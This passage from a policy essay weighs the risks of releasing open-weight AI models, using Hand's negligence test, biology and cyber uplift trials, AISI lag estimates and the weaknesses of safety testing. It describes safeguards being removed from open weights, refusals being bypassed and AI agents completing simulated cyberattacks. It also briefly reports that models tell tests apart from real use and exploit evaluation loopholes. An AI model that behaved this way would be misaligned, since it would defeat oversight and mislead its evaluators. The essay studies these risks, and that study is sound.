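This is still a single case, from a company whose business depends on open models. GLM 5.2 was already public, so restricting the next model wouldn't have changed the outcome. Closed companies could also fix part of the problem by giving vetted investigators a version that refuses less. The case does show that defenders lose something when every capable model has the same filters.

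If open weights help defenders analyze logs, that is only weak evidence that they would help with biological defenses such as vaccines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A software company, by contrast, can sometimes repair a flaw in days. An analyst should therefore estimate the defensive value of open weights separately for each harm.

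The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is one good piece of evidence about freedom from outside control, because neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched off copies on customers' own machines. An article in Lawfare recounts that Z.ai released GLM 5.2 the day after the order, promising borderless access, and that a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open weights. Z.ai couldn't have built its model in a day, so the timing shows that a substitute existed, but it doesn't show that the order caused it or that customers switched.

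Open weights don't remove dependence. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that they only partly address the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them. Another article in Lawfare compares free Chinese weights to the subsidised Chinese telecom equipment that left Ethiopia dependent on its supplier for years. The comparison is a little unfair, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears, but a country that built its public services on one would still depend on a developer for the next version.

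### Anthropic's answer and Techdirt's reply

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning American companies from using Chinese ones, because he thinks legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them. He proposes instead that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, have to go through safety testing before release. He accepts much of what the letter says about competition and control, but not that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

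In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick criticizes the company's position. The full headline adds that Anthropic just wants to ban "everything that makes them good." Masnick expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and thinks American restrictions would guarantee that the world builds on foreign ones. He also considers complaints about distillation hypocritical coming from AI companies that trained on whatever they could get, and notes that Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books.

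The headline is exaggerated, but Masnick has a point. Amodei himself says distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, so stopping it would probably make the best open-weight models worse. Mandatory testing would also be harder on open releases than it looks, because a developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters and monitoring, and has to fix a failed model by changing the model itself. The higher risk of publishing weights may justify that extra burden, but the burden still counts as part of B in Hand's test. The charge of hypocrisy may also be fair, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the models are.

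Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open-weight ones, so each of the three measures could also help its business. David Sacks has warned that scrutiny of open models could become *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Amodei denies that he aims to protect American companies. An outsider can't determine his motives and doesn't need to, but neither Nvidia nor Anthropic should supply the only estimate of B.

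### Whether a narrower measure is enough

Even when the expected harm exceeds the burden, Hand's test allows only as much restriction as is needed to avoid the danger. Suppose a release would add $500 million of expected harm, and a ban would prevent all of it at a cost of $400 million. The ban passes the first comparison. But suppose removing dangerous material from the training data would prevent $400 million of the harm and cost only $50 million. Going from that measure to a ban would prevent another $100 million of harm but cost another $350 million, so the ban goes too far. An analyst can apply the same method to other cases by starting with the mildest measure and checking whether each stricter one prevents enough extra harm to justify its extra burden.

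*Responsibility follows control*, by a supporter of open weights, proposes a similar rule that would block a release only when safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time.

The entries below are rough judgements about the main options, not measurements.

| Measure | Harm it averts | Value it keeps | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Most of the added harm, until a rival publishes an equivalent | Hosted use and older open models | Yes, but users don't get the lost time back |
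| Delay | Whatever defenders can prevent during the wait | Nearly everything, but later | Yes, until publication |
| Staged access to weights | Casual misuse, unless a copy leaks | Research and defence by approved users | Not after a leak |
| Access through servers | Much casual misuse, but less by people who can evade the safeguards | Most ordinary uses, but little privacy or independence | Yes, within hours |
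| Removing dangerous training material | Mainly biological and chemical misuse | Nearly everything outside the removed subjects | No, once the weights are out |
| Export controls on chips | Some future harm from foreign models, and none from published ones | Existing models, though later ones may be weaker | Yes, though nobody can recall chips already sold |

How much a delay achieves depends on how far the model is ahead of its open rivals. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A developer with a model at the closed frontier could therefore give defenders several months by waiting, while one whose model only matches K3 would give them almost no time. NTIA calls this gap the "policymaking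 runway." The gap is useful even if nobody delays a release, because a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model is a warning that people may soon be able to download it.

Staged access fails if a single approved user leaks the weights. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, as with restricted medical databases, but says the system would need careful design. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. It finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model, so companies would first have to agree on what each tier requires.

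Access through servers is the easiest measure to adjust. The government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the June controls altogether (HSF Kramer (2026)). Neither step would have had any effect if the weights had been published. But people who value open weights for their independence want to avoid this sort of control. Server access also doesn't prevent all misuse, since users sometimes bypass the safeguards, and a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation.

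Filtering dangerous material from the training data keeps more of the value of openness than any other measure that works against a grave harm. Tse and colleagues found that filtering resists tampering, which makes it attractive for biology, where a developer can leave out a fairly narrow body of knowledge. It is much less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes nearly the same skill as finding one to fix. Someone with the missing material could also train the model on it later. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as another possible way to make open weights safer. Any of these methods would need testing by people trying hard to restore the dangerous ability.

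### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A government could easily enforce a rule against publication by the few American companies that train very large models, but the rule wouldn't reach Moonshot or Z.ai.

A rule against using Chinese weights would be much harder to enforce. An essay in Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng's view that people share published weights around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The essay argues instead that the government could enforce a ban on dangerous models through Hugging Face and the cloud companies. NTIA also thought the government could bar platforms from carrying restricted weights.

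Both sides are partly right, because enforcement depends on the size of the model. Mistral released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to shut down, and plenty of people can run a small model at home. Very large models usually need commercial data centres, as NTIA pointed out, so American cloud companies could keep many casual users away from K3. They couldn't stop a foreign government or a well-funded group with its own machines, the kinds of users Tse and colleagues worry about most. The Atlantic Council notes that American startups and scientists regularly use open models, and a ban would deprive them of some. A general ban on using published Chinese weights therefore does badly on necessity, because it burdens law-abiding users more than dangerous ones.

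Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints." A chokepoint has to be something that many dangerous users need and few companies supply. Published weights no longer qualify once enough people have copies. Advanced chips and the machines that make them fit much better, which is why Amodei wants the controls there. Cloud computing falls in between, because it matters for the largest models but customers can go to providers abroad.

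Chip controls work slowly and affect every model a Chinese company might train, including harmless ones. They also affect Nvidia's sales and the strength of Anthropic's competitors, so both companies' opinions of them deserve some caution. Badly aimed controls can add to the danger. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from them.

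### What NTIA recommended and what Washington did

In July 2024, after a review that President Biden had ordered and that drew 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option to act.

For each risk, NTIA wanted officials to choose warning signs in advance, set a threshold for each sign and list the possible responses. It said they should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. This is a higher threshold than Hand's, under which any excess of expected harm over burden is enough. Responses could include limiting the public to hosted access, but NTIA thought this would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence.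 For some dangers it preferred measures later in the path to harm, such as restricting physical materials. It also admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

Policy since then has been less orderly. The January 2025 export rule that exempted published weights lasted only until May, and in July Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. A year later, in response to K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese labs, and another senior official accused Moonshot of training K3 by distillation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models.

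In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers still treated a ban as hypothetical. The future of chip controls was also unsettled, and on 2 December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over them and enforcing them strictly. The administration keeps its framework for reviewing new models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever set the thresholds that NTIA recommended.

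## Estimating the probability of serious misuse

To estimate the probability that a published model will lead to a disaster, analysts usually break the path to disaster into steps. Somebody has to want to cause the harm, obtain the model, get real help from it, complete the steps it can't help with, and finish before anyone stops them. The added probability (P) is roughly the product of the probabilities of these steps. Researchers can measure how much a model helps, at least for the people and tasks they test. They know far less about how many people want to kill thousands of others, or how often the police catch them first.

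### How the links multiply

Suppose that 50 groups a year seriously want to carry out a biological attack, and that a fifth of them obtain a new open-weight model and use it. Without the model, 10 per cent of these groups would get through the laboratory work that defeats most beginners. With it, 14 per cent do, so the uplift is 4 percentage points. One in a hundred of the groups that get through completes everything else, and the authorities fail to stop half of those. These figures are illustrative. They give

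P ≈ 50 × 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.002

or 0.2 per cent a year. (Strictly, this is the expected number of extra attacks, but for rare events it is almost the same as the chance of at least one.)

Halving any one factor halves P. If police stopped three-quarters of the attackers instead of half, the danger would fall by as much as if the developer halved the uplift.

The uplift depends on the baseline success rate as well as on how much the model multiplies it. If 30 per cent of the groups in the example could have done the laboratory work without the model, making success 1.4 times as likely would raise the share to 42 per cent. The uplift would then be 12 percentage points instead of 4, and P would triple.

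A subtler mistake is to multiply averages without checking that they apply to the same people. If one of the ten groups in the example is a skilled team with a 10 per cent chance of completing the remaining steps, and the other nine are amateurs with no chance, the average is still 1 per cent. P is zero if all the uplift goes to the amateurs, but if it all goes to the skilled team, as a 40-point gain, the average uplift is still 4 points and P is 2 per cent, ten times the original answer. The probability at each link therefore has to be estimated for the people who got through the earlier ones.

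Trials can measure uplift, and end-to-end trials can also measure some of the remaining steps. Download counts and running costs show roughly how easy a model is to obtain. Outsiders have only a few past cases from which to estimate intent and the chance of being caught, and governments hold much of the other evidence.

### Deciding which attacker to test for

Because P depends so heavily on who is using the model, a developer should describe the attacker before testing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes doing this with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. The developer places its imagined attacker in a tier for each attribute and records the profile in advance, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. It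 then designs the test to match the profile. An attacker with plenty of money and time can try a task a hundred times and keep the best result, so a test that counts only five attempts would underestimate what that attacker can do.

Zhang also looked at how twelve developers describe attackers in their published safety policies. Magic, a small American company, was unusually specific about one cyber threat, which it described as a malicious user with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have largely not made this kind of disclosure, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

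An attacker profile doesn't show how many attackers fit it, so it isn't enough to estimate P. It does prevent a developer from using a model's test results with beginners to reassure people about experts.

### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary internet search. Of the 57 people in the study, ten had no scientific background and 47 had scientific training and programming experience but little biology.

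The largest public trial of whether this help carries over to laboratory work found a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

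Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), and so did five without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

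That interval is wide enough to matter for P. In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of groups could do the work unaided, the model makes an attack slightly less likely at the bottom of the interval and gives an uplift of about 16 points at the top, four times the central estimate. The trial was too small to narrow the interval because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

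The trial also differs from a real attack, being easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't ask a human for help, form a team or continue after eight weeks, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

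One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' conversations and notebooks. For a task that involved assembling pieces of DNA, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and the completion rate among them was 41 per cent.

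Rodriguez and colleagues therefore attribute part of the low uplift to mistakes in the models' advice, and say 2026 models no longer make several of the important ones. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to reduce biological risks, so its staff may be inclined to take the danger seriously. The notebook evidence is still hard to dismiss, and makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to what a current model would add.

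### From helping a hacker to doing the hacking

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed even faster. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for the UK government between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people of varying skill, half of them using AI, tried to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

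In the trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those participants had to follow up three or more times. Someone using open weights can remove the safeguards and avoid this delay, so the trial may underestimate the uplift from an open model of the same ability.

A few months later, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

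For these challenges, the uplift link and the remaining-steps link have nearly merged, because the agent does almost all of the work. Measuring how much a chatbot improves a person's performance misses this. But the challenges had no defenders to detect and stop the attack, so they provide very little evidence about the last link. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that AI may be helping defenders at the same time.

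### OpenAI's worst-case test

Trials with ordinary participants don't show what an expert team could do with a published model. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least $1 million but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Taking that attacker's role, OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused dangerous requests and were as capable as it could make them in biology or hacking.

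On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside tests with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

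OpenAI published the weights after its safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions didn't reach the company's "High" level in biology or cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The comparison has two opposite biases. OpenAI didn't modify the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. But it also used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by evading the safeguards. This makes gpt-oss look less dangerous than it should, because a real attacker would have had a harder time getting the same help from o3, and OpenAI could have closed the account.

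This was a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests, but it measured only capability. OpenAI didn't estimate how many teams would make such modifications or what they would do next, and the paper has no figure for P.

### A procedure for open-weight releases

Tse and colleagues turn this kind of testing into a routine in their November 2026 framework. A developer first considers four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. The likely users range from people with no technical skill to teams with resources like the developer's own. The developer can't assess these groups separately, because a skilled team may remove the model's safeguards and publish the modified version for everyone else.

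Next, the developer tests the worst version someone could make from the weights and compares it with existing tools. It repeats the affected tests whenever it materially changes the training data, the model's abilities or the form of release. A model more capable than the best closed ones gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind them gets a simpler evaluation.

The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for modified versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or limits access to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues want the danger thresholds set lower for open models than for closed ones.

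Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its servers, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

Developers assign the zones by overall judgement, not by calculating a probability, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and a company that gains from publishing will be tempted to choose green. It would help if developers wrote down their estimate for each link, even as a wide range, so that outsiders could see which estimate determined the zone.

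### What the open-model lag does to P

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. One was a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. In the company attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune them for the tests.

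Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, found a gap at the upper end of AISI's range for the later GLM-5.3. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

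The agents that solved every challenge for under $20 in the RAND experiments ran on closed models, but by June an open model, GLM-5.2, had matched one of those models on AISI's short tasks. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker doesn't need much money to use an open model for this kind of work, at least if a hosting company will run it.

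A simple calculation shows what the lag means for a release. Let r be the extra chance of serious harm in each month that weights with a certain skill are public, and m the number of months before another developer publishes an equivalent. If r stays constant and small, then

P ≈ r × m

With an illustrative r of 0.1 per cent, publishing one month before a rival adds 0.1 per cent, and publishing six months before adds 0.6 per cent. The AISI figure is a reasonable value of m only for a company with the best closed model. Moonshot or Z.ai would instead have to estimate how soon the next open model will arrive, which could be within weeks.

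The monthly risk probably isn't constant, though. It should be highest before defenders have repaired the flaws a model can find, so delaying release only postpones the harm if nobody uses the time to repair them.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open models continue to trail closed ones by the lag AISI has estimated, one could do the same by about the middle of 2027. That assumption is very uncertain, because AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would reproduce the recent jumps in closed ones.

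### Asking forecasters for the whole probability

Forecasters can skip the chain and estimate the final probability directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

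The median answer was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

The same people predicted the results of the laboratory trial before seeing them. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Superforecasters said 16 per cent and virologists 40 per cent. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median outbreak forecast fell to 0.2 per cent, and the forecasts moved closer together. Some of that agreement may have come from forecasters seeing one another's answers.

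Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only about double the risk, presumably because most attacks would still fail at another step.

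The increase from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent is the closest figure in the survey to an added probability. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, so 100,000 deaths come to $1.42 trillion, and an added probability of 0.4 percentage points makes the expected harm $5.7 billion a year. But this covers everything AI might contribute, and a single release is responsible for only a share. If that share were a tenth, an illustrative guess, the expected harm from the release would be $570 million a year. The survey provides no basis for choosing the share.

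### Cyber models and the record so far

Ordinary cyberattacks are frequent enough that analysts can estimate a yearly rate of harm instead of the chance of one disaster, as Anterola and colleagues did. Trials and agent tests can help estimate the success rate in their calculation, but only for attacks on systems without active defenders. The number of attempts depends on how many criminals adopt the tools.

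A calculation like this can at least be compared with what happens. The illustrative inputs implied that opening a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview to everyone through a public API would raise the global cost of cybercrime by about 13 per cent. Even an increase that large would be hard to detect in global losses, because the range used for the existing total spans a factor of ten. It would be easier to detect in losses reported to a single agency and counted the same way every year.

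So far, the record of actual misuse is less alarming than the capability tests. University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a peer-reviewed study that found criminals were experimenting with AI but getting little real benefit. The researchers were more worried about legitimate companies adopting badly secured agents and AI-written code. They presented the work in June 2026, so it provides little evidence about the open models released that summer.

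In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the model had matched Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

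His comparison may also overstate GLM-5.3's capability. If the model was six or seven months behind, as Barry estimated, it would have been slightly less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release would then be weaker evidence about the risk of publishing a model as capable as Mythos.

A wave of disclosed software flaws doesn't show that open models have caused harm, since defenders look for flaws too, and finding one is only part of an attack. Lambert cites researchers at Epoch AI who used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have had to get victims to visit the page before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

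A lack of reported misuse is less reassuring for open models than for closed ones, because no developer monitors use on private machines and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

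## Why the probability estimates fail

Learned Hand himself doubted that anyone could put numbers into his formula. In December 1949, eight months before the *Dennis* opinion, he decided *Moisan v. Loftus et al* (1949), a case about a truck that had skidded on ice beside Lake Champlain in Vermont and injured a passenger. He wrote the rule for negligence as

C = P × D

where C is the care a person must take, P the probability of injury and D the possible injuries. He thought people could sometimes measure the care, but not the injuries, which vary too widely. In theory they could estimate the probability from statistics, but he observed that statistics "never are" available. The probability also changes with the severity of the injury, so nobody can settle one without the other. He concluded that such attempts are "illusory" and useful, at most, for showing which factor decides a case.

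He then used the formula that way. Vermont law let the passenger recover only if the driver had been grossly negligent. Hand reasoned that gross and ordinary negligence involve the same injuries and call for the same care, so they differ in how probable the injury is. The driver had been doing over fifty miles an hour at night, as many drivers did, and had mistaken the ice for water in April, when hard frosts were uncommon. Hand thought the truck had been unlikely to leave the road, and the passenger lost.

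Disputes about releasing a model often come down to the added probability of harm (P). Two people may roughly agree about how bad a pandemic would be and how much would be lost by delaying release, yet their estimates of P may differ a hundredfold. Some errors bias the estimate in a known direction, and an analyst can correct for them by adjusting it. Other errors only make P less certain, so the analyst should widen the range without assuming that the true value lies at the high end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about gaps in safety testing, which create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a dangerous hidden ability.

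### Too few disasters to count

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have records of many past fires. Analysts have no such record of mass-casualty attacks that depended on a published model, so they have no rate to start from.

The record of protected speech was weak evidence about very rare harms, and a record of releases without a catastrophe would be too. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/n. Suppose, for illustration, that developers had published 300 powerful models without a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. The risk could still be as high as 1 per cent per release, or as low as one in a million. The expected loss from one release would be $10 billion at the higher rate and $1 million at the lower one. Hand's test would give opposite answers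 at the two rates for almost any realistic burden.

Records are sparse even for lesser harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks. This lack of data widens the range of P without showing whether the true figure is higher or lower.

One partial remedy is to test the method on smaller disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that if a method also predicts how often smaller disasters happen, an analyst can compare the prediction with the record. A chain of steps that implies one successful biological attack in every thousand attempts also implies 999 failures, and the police ought to have noticed some of them. The check is weaker if the people who attempt large attacks differ from those who attempt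 small ones.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to doubts like Hand's with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. This applies to model releases, because withholding a model also has drawbacks. The argument justifies using a rough estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more trustworthy.

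### Attackers who choose their method

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of the bioterrorism risk from 28 disease agents. Experts assigned a probability to each step of an attack, such as choosing a target or acquiring a pathogen, and computer models multiplied these probabilities together. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found fundamental problems with this assessment. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other members of the review committee objected that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures.

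They compared it with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the same method would have given one small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to it choosing aeroplanes. Multiplying the two would have made the danger look insignificant. But al-Qaeda was looking for a target and a weapon that suited its goals, so its choices weren't random.

The mistake is to treat an attacker's choice as a matter of chance. Multiplying probabilities is not itself wrong, because adding up every combination of target and weapon gives the whole risk. Suppose an attacker has ten possible methods, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a new model raises one of them to 50 per cent. An analyst who assumes the attacker is equally likely to choose any of the ten will conclude that the release adds 4.9 percentage points to the chance of success. But an attacker who knows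 which method is best will use it, so the release adds 49 points.

The analyst can also overestimate the probability that a release adds. If one of the other methods needs no AI and already works 60 per cent of the time, a well-informed attacker will ignore the new model. The release then adds nothing, but the analyst still estimates an increase of 4.9 percentage points. These figures are also illustrative. Treating attackers as random therefore makes the total danger look too small, but it can make the added probability look either too small or too large.

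Parnell and colleagues recommend models that calculate which action would best serve the attacker's goals, instead of asking experts to guess. For a release, this means comparing the attacker's best option with and without the AI model. The result may be too high, because real attackers misjudge their options. It is still useful as an upper limit, and a random choice of action can serve as a rough comparison.

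### Tests that stop too early

A safety test measures what a model did with particular tools, instructions and computing power. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's abilities leaves these out, it describes the test setup rather than the model. It cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, that when testers give models better tools and instructions, the models often succeed at tasks they had failed.

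More computing power alone can greatly improve a model's performance. AISI ran seven models on simulated cyberattacks and varied how many tokens, or fragments of words, each could process. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and AISI found no point at which the gains levelled off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get these gains. A developer that stops testing at 10 million tokens will therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with more.

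The size of this error depends on the task. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. On a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Feedback from laboratory biology is slow, and a model can't get it by itself, so a short test probably understates the danger of hacking more than the danger of biological weapons.

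Models can also behave differently during testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Other flaws make models look more capable than they are. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, and a simulated company without defenders is easier to break into than a real one. The same test can understate a model's ability and still overstate how much damage people will do with it.

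Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who warned the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The upper end of the range of plausible probabilities therefore stayed high, although the admission doesn't mean that the model could give such help.

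Testers can improve the estimates by raising the budget in steps and reporting performance at each step, so that readers can see whether it is still climbing. For open weights, they can also test a modified version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Few developers do this kind of testing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

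### What people add after release

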